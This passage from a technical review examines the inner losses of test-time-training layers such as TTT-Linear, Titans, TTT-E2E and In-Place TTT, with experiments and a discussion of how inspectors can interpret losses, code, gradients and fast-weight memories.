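| Prediction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Norm-matched | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| Ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |
| Frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |

Freezing the memory raises perplexity to more than 50, so the networks depend heavily on their inner updates. Reversing the updates raises it to between 1,500 and 2,600, which is 30 to 48 times as high as with no updates. Reversal gives later layers misleading information, whereas freezing mostly leaves them with less information.

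Removing the prediction had a much smaller effect. It raised perplexity by about 3%, and rescaling the gradient hardly changed this. Yet the prediction is what distinguishes a squared-error loss from a dot-product loss, and so lets a memory correct its own errors. On this text, the networks depended far more on having the updates than on including the prediction in them. Near the start of a passage, removing the prediction raised perplexity only slightly or even lowered it, and the increase was generally larger later on. This would be consistent with a memory slowly filling with uncorrected associations, but Hu did not test whether this was the cause.

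The 3% is not a clean measure of the value of error correction. Because of the normalisation, the remaining part of the gradient still depends on what the memory contains, so it may also correct some errors. The rest of the network was not retrained, which might have reduced the loss. The test used only one novel, which may have been in the training data, and few passages in an ordinary novel are likely to require replacing one fact with another. Hu did not run the comparison on TTT-MLP, and suggests testing more documents and facts that explicitly change partway through the text.

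### Training with ascent on the squared-error loss

The *War and Peace* experiment does not contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because the two papers changed the sign under different conditions and used different losses. With the squared-error loss, reversing signs elsewhere in the network cannot fully undo a reversed step.

Suppose again that the memory is one number that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the value is 2. If each descent step halves the error, the memory goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Ascent steps of the same size take it to −1, −2.5 and −4.75, and the error grows by half each time. If the target is changed to −2, ascent takes the memory to 1, 2.5 and 4.75, which still moves it further from its target with each step. The part of the update that comes from the target can change sign harmlessly, but changing the sign of the part that comes from the prediction makes the error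 grow instead of shrink.

Hu trained small networks to see whether the direction of the inner loss matters when the outer loop can adapt. In each trial, the network saw 12 labelled examples from up to eight classes and had to classify another. Its memory used the plain squared-error loss and took either descent or ascent steps throughout training. Over three runs each, the descent networks averaged 79.5% accuracy and the ascent networks 70.4%.

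The ascent networks clearly learned the task, since guessing would give 12.5%. Twelve examples spread over eight classes leave little time for errors to build up. With keys of length one and this experiment's step size of 0.35, each ascent write multiplies what the memory already returns for that key by 1.35. Three writes to the same key multiply it by about 2.5, and twelve by about 37. A longer text that keeps reusing similar keys would probably be harder for an ascent network, unless normalisation or fading limited the growth.

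The nine-point gap is evidence that the sign of a squared-error loss can matter even after retraining. It comes from one small task, and Hu used the same settings for both versions without searching for ones that might suit ascent better. Nobody has reported the corresponding experiment with a large TTT-Linear network. Neither paper tests reversing the step in a trained LaCT network without retraining it. That would probably do serious harm, because later layers would receive the stored values with the wrong sign.

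### Is a loss that can disappear still a goal?

The sign of the dot-product loss has no meaning on its own. A layer that uses gradient ascent on this loss could behave exactly like one that uses descent, though a reviewer who found ascent in the code might think the layer's goal was to get its values wrong. To know what the sign does, the reviewer would also need the learned weights before and after the memory. This differs from an ordinary goal, such as winning a game, where maximising and minimising the score require opposite behaviour.

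Rewriting a layer as linear attention changes its description but none of its outputs, so it cannot remove a goal the layer had. It can only show that the layer can be described without that goal. Whether the loss is still a useful description depends on what it helps us predict, and one way to test this is to disturb the memory.

Suppose a memory should return 2 for a certain key, but something unusual in the text has pushed its answer to 6. If the layer then reads the correct key-value pair three more times, the delta rule with a step size of 1/2 brings the answer to 4, 3 and 2.5. It would approach 2 from any other starting point too, which the squared-error loss predicts because its minimum is at 2. Linear attention goes from 6 to 8, 10 and 12, and the original disturbance never goes away, because its loss sets the direction of each write but has no minimum.

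In the first case, one can still write the layer as linear attention, with effective values −2, −1 and −0.5. But calculating them requires knowing how far the memory is from its target at each step. The error has moved to a different part of the formula, and the memory still returns to 2. In this limited sense, the squared-error loss remains a goal for the memory even after the rewriting. The case for calling the dot-product loss with a linear memory a goal is much weaker, since the description "add this value under this key" is just as informative.

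Hu measures this difference in a simulation where a memory stores an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same key. The score is how much more the memory's answer resembles the new value than the old one. With a step size of 1, the delta rule scores 0.999 without noise and 0.128 at the highest noise level. The additive rule of linear attention scores within 0.001 of zero at every noise level, so its answer resembles both values about equally.

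The delta rule also loses most of this preference when its steps are small. By Hu's formula for repeated writes without noise, a memory with a step size of 0.01 scores only 0.07 after ten old and ten new writes, and about 0.6 after a hundred of each. Typical step sizes in the layers of the 760-million-parameter TTT-Linear network ranged from about 0.001 to 0.04. The formula doesn't apply directly to this network because of its normalisation, but steps this small suggest that the memory may approach its targets slowly. Together with the 3% worsening from removing the prediction, this makes it doubtful that driving the inner loss to its minimum accounts for much of what these memories contribute to the network.

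## What changes when the inner loss is next-token prediction?

The layers described so far train their memories on learned keys and values. Other designs train on the text itself. As the network reads, it predicts each next token, then adjusts some of its weights to make the token that actually follows more likely. The idea is older than TTT layers. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used it in earlier language models, under the name dynamic evaluation, and in 2022 Kevin Clark and colleagues gave a Transformer an extra feed-forward layer that learned this way as it read. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most developed version, TTT-E2E.

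### How TTT-E2E learns from a text

TTT-E2E starts from a Transformer with sliding-window attention, in which each token can look back only at the last 8,000 or so tokens. Between the attention layers are feed-forward layers, small networks that process each token separately. The ones in the last quarter of the network serve as the memory. The network reads a text in chunks of about 1,000 tokens:

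1. It reads a chunk with its current weights and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position.
2. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69.
3. One gradient step on the average loss changes the feed-forward layers in the last quarter.
4. The network reads the next chunk with the new weights.

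In symbols, with W for the weights that change and b for the number of tokens in a chunk:

ℓ_t(W) = −log p(x_t | earlier tokens in the window; W)

W_i = W_(i-1) − η (1/b) Σ_(t in chunk i) ∇ℓ_t(W_(i-1))

A text of 128,000 tokens gives about 128 steps. The weights cannot yet hold anything from the chunk the network is reading, so the attention window must be at least as long as a chunk.

The outer loop trains the starting weights W_0, along with the weights that stay fixed during reading, to minimise:

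L(W_0) = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_(t in chunk i) ℓ_t(W_(i-1))

T is the length of the text. This formula scores each token with the weights from before the update on that token's chunk, so the network is never scored on a token it has already trained on. The inner and outer loops both use the next-token prediction loss, whereas in a key-value network only the outer loop does.

Tandon and colleagues show why the outer loop is necessary by testing a small network that has no attention and so processes only one token at a time. When they trained it in the ordinary way and added inner steps only at test time, the steps improved its predictions slightly. When they trained it through the inner steps, it predicted texts of 128 tokens almost as well as a network with full attention. Both versions had the same architecture and inner loss.

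The full design has two safeguards. The attention layers stay fixed while the network processes text, because updating them made the outer loop unstable. Each block that learns also has a second feed-forward layer that never changes, to protect what the network had learned before it processed the text.

### What the change of loss achieves

Tandon and colleagues trained networks with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on contexts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. With 760 million parameters and 8,000 tokens, they went from a key-value design in the style of LaCT to TTT-E2E in steps:

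| Network | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 2.827 |
| With key-value memories | 2.818 |
| With a simpler readout | 2.819 |
| With a next-token loss instead of the key-value losses | 2.806 |
| TTT-E2E (fewer but larger memories) | 2.805 |

Replacing the key-value loss with next-token prediction accounts for nearly all the improvement over the key-value design. It lowers perplexity by about 1.3%, a larger reduction than key-value memories gave over having no memory. With inner updates turned off in training as well as at test time, the TTT-E2E architecture had a loss of 2.825, so the architecture contributes almost nothing.

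At 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted books slightly better than full attention and kept about the same lead from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet, Mamba 2 and the key-value design fell behind full attention as the texts got longer. TTT-E2E also processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention, and NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports a factor of 35 for 2 million tokens. Training is slower, by a factor of 3.4 on short texts, because it requires computing gradients of gradients.

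Better prediction did not come with better recall. On three tests that hide a short string in 128,000 tokens of other text, full attention found the string 99%, 86% and 64% of the time, while TTT-E2E found it 6%, 5% and 3% of the time. TTT-E2E's attention window covers about 6% of such a text, so it probably found few strings outside that window. The key-value design did no better, so changing the loss neither caused nor fixed this weakness. Tandon and colleagues describe their method as compression, which drops details that look irrelevant.

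Part of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention also appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, when the two networks do the same computation with different weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the first chunk because later weights will handle the rest. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the lead then stays roughly constant up to 8,000 tokens rather than growing. They add that the comparison is uneven at that length, because TTT-E2E stores about 50% more data per text than full attention does. At 128,000 tokens full attention stores more, because its list of keys and values has grown sixteenfold. The updates must also help by then, because the same Transformer with a sliding window and no updates performs much worse.

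### The argument against reconstruction

In-Place TTT applies a similar idea to models that already exist. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), at ByteDance and Peking University, describe it in *In-Place Test-Time Training*. It adds no new layer for the memory. Instead it updates the last matrix of existing feed-forward layers, W_down, which turns a token's internal activations z into the layer's output. The activations serve as the key. For each token, the update is:

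W_down ← W_down + η v̂ zᵀ

The target v̂ contains information about the tokens that follow. Feng and colleagues argue that reconstruction, where the target comes from the current token, is a poor choice for a language model. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", after which the model should predict "Curie". Let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "Marie" and (0, 1) for "Curie", and let z be 1 at both mentions of "Marie". With a learning rate of 0.5, a memory that stores the current token adds (0.5, 0) to the output at the second "Marie", making "Marie" more likely, while one that stores the next token adds (0, 0.5), making "Curie" more likely.

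The theorem generalises this example. Let c² be the smallest squared length of an embedding, a the expected overlap between the activations at the two mentions, and ε the largest overlap between the embeddings of different tokens. On average, the next-token target raises the correct token's score by at least ηc²a and changes any other score by at most ηεa. The reconstruction target changes the correct token's score by at most ηεa, which is close to zero.

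The theorem assumes that the reconstruction target is the current token's own embedding, which weakens it as evidence against trained key-value layers. In the higher layers of a network, the representation of "Curie" can also contain information about the previous word, "Marie". Training could then set θ_K to pick out "Marie" and θ_V to pick out "Curie", and the layer would store the useful association even though both come from the same token's representation.

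Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without In-Place TTT, and tested both versions on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding and combining facts in long texts. In-Place TTT raised accuracy from 74.3% to 78.7% on texts of 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000, but lowered it from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4,000. It also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B by 2 to 3 points at 64,000 tokens. Models with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters trained from scratch had lower perplexity with In-Place TTT than with LaCT or DeltaNet.

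### Which targets are actual tokens?

The inner loss of In-Place TTT resembles a next-token loss less than the argument for it suggests. The layer computes v̂ by mixing the embeddings of neighbouring tokens and multiplying the result by a matrix. The embeddings, the mixture and the matrix are all learned during training. Designers could set them so that v̂ is exactly the next token's embedding, but Feng and colleagues found that removing either the learned mixture or the learned matrix hurt performance. The loss is also a dot product, so the layer would make the same write even if the model already gave "Curie" a probability of 99%.

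Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) make a similar criticism in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, where they call such targets learned proxies. Their alternative, TTT-NTP, uses the representation that the same layer receives at the next token. A learned matrix still transforms it, and training shapes the representation too, so this target isn't an actual token either. They compared the methods on RULER, giving each one the same extra training:

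| Model | As released | Extra training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.80% | 49.94% | 51.76% | 59.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.60% | 62.93% | 62.15% | 73.63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.92% | 77.71% | 77.33% | 85.98% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.55% | 68.86% | 66.89% | 71.43% |

In-Place TTT did worse than the released model in all four cases, but in three of them extra training alone caused a comparable drop. The extra training also used only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens, much less than Feng and colleagues used. So the table doesn't refute their results.

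TTT-NTP's lead also depends on how it updates its weights. When it reads a prompt, it solves a regression for the best change to W_down, using up to 8,192 tokens. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the regression with a simple dot-product write, Llama's score fell from 59.70% to 12.61%. They tested the target separately on Qwen3-4B, keeping the update the same. Using the next representation as the target beat using any of three learned mixtures of neighbouring ones by about five points or more at every length.

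A smaller experiment uses the true next-token loss and updates the weights after every token. In *GradLev*, Liu and Liu (2026) make this practical by training a helper network to predict the gradients for a whole text at once, then discarding the helper before use. A model with 300 million parameters that updated only its last feed-forward layer reached a prediction loss of 2.5707, compared with 2.5726 when updating every 256 tokens and 2.5733 with no updates. The gains are tiny, which fits Tandon and colleagues' finding that updating only the last layer is not enough on long texts.

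| Design | Target of the inner loss | What training can change in the target |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear | A projection of the current token | The projection and the token's representation |
| In-Place TTT | A mixture of nearby token embeddings | The embeddings, the mixture and a projection |
| TTT-NTP | A projection of the next representation | The projection and the representation |
| TTT-E2E, GradLev | The next token | Nothing |

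### What a token target makes readable

All these designs have an explicit inner loss, but only a loss on actual tokens can be interpreted without studying the trained weights. A loss of 2.805 means that the network gave the actual tokens a geometric mean probability of about 6%. Training cannot lower this loss by shrinking the target or setting it to zero, as it could with θ_V. The loss also allows a direct comparison between two networks with the same tokenizer, even if their internal representations have nothing in common.

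In key-value layers, Liu and colleagues found that a lower inner loss went with worse performance. In TTT-E2E, the inner loss on a new chunk before the update is the network's test loss, so a lower value means better performance. This doesn't hold for the loss on the same chunk after the update, because a network that took many more steps on each chunk might memorise it and predict the next one worse. Readers therefore still need to know whether the loss was measured before or after the update.

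*GradMem* (2026) also uses token targets. Its model writes a text into a small memory by gradient descent, then answers questions without seeing the text. Extra gradient steps lowered the inner loss and raised the share of correct answers. Because the loss is a sum over actual tokens, the researchers could also see what the memory retained. In a task with pairs of keys and values, the loss fell on the values and hardly changed on the keys, which makes sense if the question already supplies the key. If the targets were learned vectors, the researchers would first have to work out what each vector represents.

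### What the starting weights decide

Two networks trained on the same target can learn different things from it, depending on their starting weights. Suppose a model's score for the correct next word is a × b, and its answer to an unrelated question depends only on a. A gradient step that raises the score changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. If the model starts with a = 1 and b = 0, a step of size 0.5 gives a = 1 and b = 0.5. If it starts with a = 0 and b = 1, a step of the same size gives a = 0.5 and b = 1. The score rises from 0 to 0.5 in both cases, so the two models have equal losses before the step and equal losses after it, but only the second model changes its answer to the unrelated question.

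The outer loop can choose starting weights from which next-token training helps with another task. The clearest demonstration is *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its model reads eight attempts at a problem by other models and takes gradient steps that make the text of those attempts more likely, changing only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The outer loop trains the adapter's starting weights so that the model writes a good solution after these steps. In one test, on problems from the mathematics competition AIME 2025, all eight attempts ended in a wrong answer, but a 4-billion-parameter model still answered 69.5% correctly. A version trained on the same problems and solutions, but with the attempts in its prompt, answered 16.7% correctly.

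The inner loss rewards predicting the text of the wrong answers, so judging by the loss alone, one would expect the model to repeat them. Without any attempts, the model scored 71.7% when it could reason at length, so the result does not show that wrong attempts are better than none. But Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of wrong attempts, which suggests that the model learns something useful from them through the updates.

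Without such an outer loop, next-token training on a text can be a poor way to learn from it. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a method for storing a collection of documents in a small trained cache. According to *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), training that cache by plain next-token prediction did far worse than putting the documents in the prompt. The *Cartridges* method instead generates conversations about the documents and trains the cache to match the predictions of a model that has the documents in its prompt. The next-token loss directly rewards only reproducing a document, which is evidently a different skill from answering questions about it.

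### A broader goal

A next-token loss falls when the model learns anything that helps it predict the text, whereas a key-value loss depends only on whether one memory returns a particular vector. Names and facts can help with prediction, but so can a writer's style, false claims that the text repeats, and the way a character in a dialogue responds to requests. If a document contains fifty confident answers in the same wrong format, a model lowers its loss by becoming more likely to produce a fifty-first. The loss doesn't distinguish between learning that the document contains these answers and becoming inclined to give them.

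The updates also change weights that do more than store the current text. In the 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E network, they change 88 million weights in ordinary feed-forward layers, whereas a key-value step changes only memories built to store that text. How these broader updates might affect a model's safety training is a separate question.

Breadth also creates a practical problem, because most of a long text may have nothing to do with what the user wants. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested In-Place TTT on questions about long chat histories, where it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model only from 33.4% to 33.6%. Strengthening the updates from passages that contained the answer raised accuracy to 37.8%, while strengthening those from irrelevant passages lowered it to 29.6%. Their method therefore uses the model's own output layer to estimate how relevant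 each passage is to the user's question, and scales the update accordingly. This narrows what the memory learns, but it makes the updates depend on a learned judgement again.

TTT-E2E also trains on text it generates, taking a gradient step after about 1,000 tokens just as it does with text it is given. If it samples words exactly according to its own probabilities, the average change from these steps is zero. For example, suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. A step after "yes" raises the score of "yes" in proportion to 0.3, and a step after "no" lowers it in proportion to 0.7, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. But Tandon and colleagues, like most people who generate text, excluded the least likely words and penalised repetition. The average step then shifts the model toward whatever these sampling rules produce. In their one test of training on generated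 text, the model continued passages from books for 8,000 tokens, and the roughly 20 samples they inspected looked reasonable.

So far, designers have mostly chosen either a narrow loss with a learned target or a broad loss with a target anyone can read, but the mathematics also allows a narrow loss with a readable target. For example, a designer could compute the next-token loss only on names, dates and numbers, which would make the model less likely to pick up a text's manner or opinions. The update could still change other behaviour, because the starting weights determine its side effects, and the network would probably lose some of the predictive benefit that motivated the broader loss.

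## What can an inspector learn from the loss, the code and the fast weights?

An inspector of a TTT layer can examine the formula for the inner loss, the running code, the loss or gradient at each token, the learned projections and the fast weights. The formula takes a minute to read, but interpreting the fast weights is still a research problem.

An inspector can use the formula to rule out an extra term that rewards, say, long conversations, but the formula doesn't show what the keys and values contain. It may also differ from the loss the program uses.

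### When the code differs from the formula

According to the formula for TTT-Linear, the memory learns to return the value when it receives the key. Hu read the released code and found that the target is instead the value minus the key, and that the code normalises the memory's output before comparing it with that target.

Neither difference is a mistake. In their implementation details, Sun and colleagues define the small model as f(x) = x + LN(Wx), where LN is a normalisation called LayerNorm. For a key k and a value v, this gives:

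||k + LN(Wk) − v||² = ||LN(Wk) − (v − k)||²

Adding the key to the output has the same effect as subtracting it from the target. An inspector needs to know this because the vector to search for in the matrix is v minus the key, rather than v.

LayerNorm has a larger effect. It takes the d numbers in the memory's raw output z = Wk, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation s. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β:

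ẑ = (z − μ)/s, y = γẑ + β

For example, (3, 1, 3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). The vector (6, 2, 6, 2) also becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), because its mean and standard deviation are both twice as large.

When training of the network begins, every gain is 1 and every offset is 0, so y is just ẑ. Writing t for the target v − k and putting a half in front of the loss, we can expand the square:

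½||ẑ − t||² = ½||ẑ||² − ẑ·t + ½||t||²

In an ordinary squared-error loss, the first term makes a gradient step subtract the current prediction. But here the numbers in ẑ always have a mean square of 1, so ||ẑ||² equals d whatever the memory predicts, and its gradient is zero. The last term doesn't involve the memory. This leaves only −ẑ·t, a dot-product loss on the normalised prediction.

Hu gets the same result from the gradient with respect to z, in a form that also covers later training:

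g = (1/s) P[γ(y − t)], where P[u] = u − mean(u) − ẑ mean(ẑu)

Products of two vectors here are entry by entry. At the start, the part of g that comes from the prediction is P[ẑ]/s. Since ẑ has mean 0 and mean square 1, P[ẑ] = ẑ − 0 − ẑ = 0. The program adds one millionth to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves a remainder that is negligible unless the memory's output barely varies.

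An inspector who had read only the formula would expect the memory to shorten answers that are too long, but at initialization it can correct only their direction. The term −ẑ·t is lowest when ẑ points the same way as the target (after subtracting the target's mean), and the gradient vanishes there. The loss in the code therefore has a minimum, unlike the plain dot-product loss, but that minimum determines only the answer's direction.

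Training then makes the gains uneven, which brings back some of the prediction term. The amount depends on the text. Suppose ẑ is (1, −1, 1, −1) and s is 1. If the squared gains are (1, 2, 1, 2), the prediction term still cancels. If they are (1, 1, 2, 2), it becomes (−½, ½, ½, −½). Both sets of gains have the same mean and spread, so an inspector could not tell from those summary statistics which case applies.

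Hu therefore measured the term in three trained networks as they processed passages from *War and Peace*. The ratio below is the size of the prediction's part of the gradient divided by the size of the whole gradient, averaged over the layers.

| Network | Mean ratio |
|---|---|
| TTT-Linear, 760M | 0.265 |
| TTT-Linear, 1.3B | 0.251 |
| TTT-MLP, 760M | 0.318 |

Each ratio is the size of the prediction's contribution divided by the size of the whole gradient, so it can exceed 1. If the prediction contributed 3 and the target −4, the whole gradient would have size 1 and the ratio would be 3. The ratios come from one passage for the first network and four for each of the others. Layers with more uneven gains tended to have higher ratios, but the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.51, and the 1.3-billion-parameter network had more uneven gains than the smaller TTT-Linear network but a slightly lower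 ratio. The ratio doesn't measure how useful the correction is. Hu tested that by removing the prediction from the running network, which raised perplexity by about 3%.

### When there is no code to read

Google's researchers published Titans without its code. The paper gives the inner loss in one line but only briefly describes normalisation, gating and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In TTT-Linear, the code differs from the formula only by a residual connection and a normalisation.

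In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tried to rebuild Titans from the original paper. They could not tell whether the network makes its predictions from all the chunks of a text or only the last one, or how it reduces its output to the original size after combining the memory with attention. They also could not tell whether the main block is a single shallow unit or a layer to stack many times. The original paper also omitted the number of attention heads and the method for encoding positions. An inspector can't infer any of these details from the inner loss.

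Di Nepi and colleagues tried several plausible versions of the Titans design. In their reconstruction, the memory helped. Removing it lowered accuracy on a task of filling in missing words from 5.51% to 5.23%, and adding it raised a ranking score for film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.44. But on time series, the memory did not match the results in the Titans paper. They attribute the gap to their lightweight implementation and the model's sensitivity to tuning. Without the original code, they could not check how much of the gap came from a wrong guess about the design.

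They also froze everything except the memory and trained the memory on its own loss. For 50 passes over the data, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen projections no longer suited the changing memory. An inspector who could see only the inner loss would probably have thought the system was learning.

### Watching the loss and the gradient

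A running TTT layer doesn't normally report its loss. A gradient step needs only the gradient, and the fast implementation avoids computing even that for separate tokens. For a linear memory without normalisation, and a group of tokens whose keys and values form the columns of the matrices K and V, the new weights are:

W_new = W_old − 2η(W_old K − V)Kᵀ

Sun and colleagues' dual form adds up every token's gradient in one matrix product. It skips the individual gradients and the intermediate memories, and makes training more than five times as fast.

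Monitoring therefore takes extra computation, though sometimes only a little. The columns of W_old K − V are the errors, so the loss before the update is the sum of their squared lengths. The size of one token's gradient is twice the length of its error times the length of its key, which can be computed without building a matrix. The loss after the update takes more computation because the program has to read again, this time from the updated memory. With the dot-product loss and a linear memory, the update contains no prediction, so even the loss before the update needs an extra read. Monitoring a model like Qwen3.8 would produce 8,832 such measurements per token.

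Titans calls the gradient "surprise", because people remember events that violate their expectations. The text describes it as the gradient with respect to the input, but the formula subtracts it from the memory, so it must be the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. A monitor built from the text's description would record the wrong quantity.

Whether the gradient's size measures surprise depends on the loss. Suppose a token with key 1 and value 2 keeps repeating. With the squared-error loss and steps that halve the error, the gradient's size falls from 4 to 2 to 1 as the memory learns the token. With the dot-product loss and a linear memory, the size is 2 every time, so by this measure the hundredth repetition is as surprising as the first. In TTT-Linear, LayerNorm also divides the gradient by s, the standard deviation of the memory's output. A memory that returns (6, 2, 6, 2)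 therefore gets half the gradient of one that returns (3, 1, 3, 1), even though the two have the same loss. A falling gradient could mean that the memory has learned the text, or only that its outputs have grown.

The size of a gradient also doesn't measure how much a token matters to people. A harmless misspelling may produce a large gradient, while a false claim may produce a small one if the document has already made it ten times. An inspector can't ignore tokens with small gradients either. In Titans, momentum keeps changing the memory after the gradient has shrunk, so an alarm based only on the current gradient would miss part of the change.

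### Reading the projections

The projections θ_K and θ_V stay fixed after training, so an inspector needs to study them only once and can draw some firm conclusions from them. For example, if θ_V maps a direction of x to zero, the value can't contain anything from that direction. Large models have many such directions, since x typically has thousands of entries and a value may have only 128.

But the guarantee covers only one memory, and another memory in the same layer may keep what this one discards. Gated DeltaNet also blends the keys and values of the last few tokens before it writes, so a value depends on earlier tokens as well as its own.

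The remaining directions are harder to interpret. The inspector faces the same problem with them as with an ordinary network, and needs the same tools.

### Reading the fast weights

Ordinary attention is easier to trace than a fixed-size memory because it keeps each token's key and value as a separate entry. The entries are still learned vectors, but an inspector can see, for example, that the twelfth token received three quarters of the attention weight for an output.

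A matrix memory adds its writes together. In the earlier two-token example, the final memory returned (1, 0.5) for the key (1, 0). Starting from an empty memory, one token with that key and the value (2, 1) would have left the same matrix, so an inspector couldn't tell from the fast weights which text the layer had read.

An inspector who has the text can replay it through the model and record the writes to memory. Keeping every version of the memory is less practical. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, report that the memories of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer model, take 113.2 megabytes for each request. Saving a copy after each of 10,000 tokens would take about 1.1 terabytes, while the model's attention layers would need about 250 megabytes to store the same text.

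Ma and colleagues also examined the contents of all 1,728 Gated DeltaNet memories in the model after it had read web texts of 3,584 tokens. In the median memory, a single direction accounted for 85% of the energy, which is the sum of the squared entries. The direction was nearly the same for unrelated texts, and even for random tokens.

This happens because the values have a large part in common, which the memory keeps adding up. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values (5, 1) and (5, −1). After a full write of each, the memory's energy is 25 + 1 + 25 + 1 = 52. The shared 5 accounts for 50 of that, or 96%, and the part that distinguishes the two values accounts for the other 4%.

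Ma and colleagues call the common part a state sink. When they replaced each memory's sink with its average over other texts, the prediction loss on the next 512 tokens rose by only 0.002. Removing the sink raised it by 0.073, and removing everything else raised it by 0.067. The network needs the sink, but the sink's contents hardly depend on the text, so an inspector who looked for the largest pattern in the matrix would mostly find something that stays the same from text to text.

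The remainder is smaller and simpler, with six directions holding 90% of the energy in the median memory. This should make it easier to read, but much of it concerns very recent text. The typical time scale is about 17 tokens in the median memory and exceeds 100 tokens in only 28% of memories. An inspector looking for traces of an instruction from several pages earlier would do best to start with that 28% and the attention layers.

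### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

Researchers often test for stored information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. Three 2026 studies of recurrent memories show that probe results are hard to interpret.

In *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), a small network memorised pairs and answered questions about them. Erasing its first memory block before the question reduced accuracy to below 4%, while erasing the second left it above 99%, which showed that the network relied on the first. Yet none of the linear probes could recover the stored values from that block with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means an identical direction), even though the network could use the information there to answer.

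*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) describes networks that had stored associations but could not retrieve them. These networks had failed to learn a recall task and answered no better than chance, but a linear probe could decode about 52% of the associations from their memories. The probe used the key under which the network had stored each pair, and a control with the wrong key showed that the information was specific to the pair.

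Probe accuracy can also match the model's behaviour. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) trained probes on the memory of Mamba, a recurrent model, to identify a person's profession from 20 possibilities. The probes did better on the version of the task where Mamba was more accurate. Given the first two studies, though, an inspector can't count on this. To show that the network uses a piece of information, the inspector has to change the memory and see whether the output changes.

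In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) made such changes in the Gated DeltaNet memories of a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. He used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each network state as a combination of a few of them. Each pattern has the same form as one write to the memory, a column multiplied by a row. Some patterns had recognisable triggers, such as list numbering or pieces of a name the text had just introduced.

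Young replaced individual writes with the best-matching pattern. At 92.4% of the 4,851 positions he tested, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did, but deletion is an easy baseline to beat. In the layer he studied most, the median KL divergence from the original output distribution was 0.40 with the pattern and 1.09 with deletion. The pattern captured part of what the write did, but the predictions still changed noticeably.

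Because the update rule is explicit, Young could also estimate the effect of a write before making it:

change in a word's score ≈ decay × (key part · query) × (value part · word's output vector)

The decay is the fraction of the write that survives until the model reads it. If the decay is 0.5 and the two dot products are 0.8 and 2, the word's score should rise by 0.8. For eight selected patterns, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes. In a broader test of 2,000 edits, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time, but the predicted and actual sizes correlated at only 0.16.

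This is evidence that knowing a layer's algebra helps people predict its behaviour. But Young needed only the rule for writing, fading and reading, not the inner loss. The same estimate would work for linear attention with decay, where the case for calling the loss a goal is much weaker.

When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting values, fewer than 1% of the patterns matched. The method also does not yet scale well. With the same recipe on one memory in a 4-billion-parameter model, the patterns beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, and the formula failed too. Yet the larger model's autoencoder reproduced the memory's numbers more accurately than the smaller model's did. An inspector could therefore describe the fast weights accurately using patterns that don't correspond to anything the model does.

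### Looking for an objective that nobody wrote

How much work does a written loss save? von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, did the work without one. They trained small Transformers to predict artificial sequences, such as the states of a linear system in which each state is a fixed matrix times the one before. They suspected that the networks had learned to fit a model Φ to the sequence so far, by reducing this loss:

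L(Φ) = Σ ½||s_(i+1) − Φs_i||²

Here s_i is the i-th state in the sequence, and the sum runs over the pairs the network has seen. The network's code contained no such loss.

Von Oswald and colleagues first proved that one layer of linear attention can take a gradient step on this loss, by writing down weights that do so. They then compared this construction with trained networks. A single trained layer matched it almost exactly in both weights and errors. Deeper networks were harder to explain. For six layers of linear attention, they could describe each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, but they found that description difficult to interpret as optimization.

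Probes showed that the next state became easier to decode from one layer to the next. This is only weak evidence for the proposed algorithm, because it would be true of almost any network that builds up its prediction gradually. A second, more specific kind of probe tested for an intermediate quantity that the algorithm computes on the way to the least-squares solution, and this also became easier to decode with depth. In complete Transformers with softmax attention, the errors of 3-layer and 7-layer networks closely followed those of 3 and 7 steps of the algorithm.

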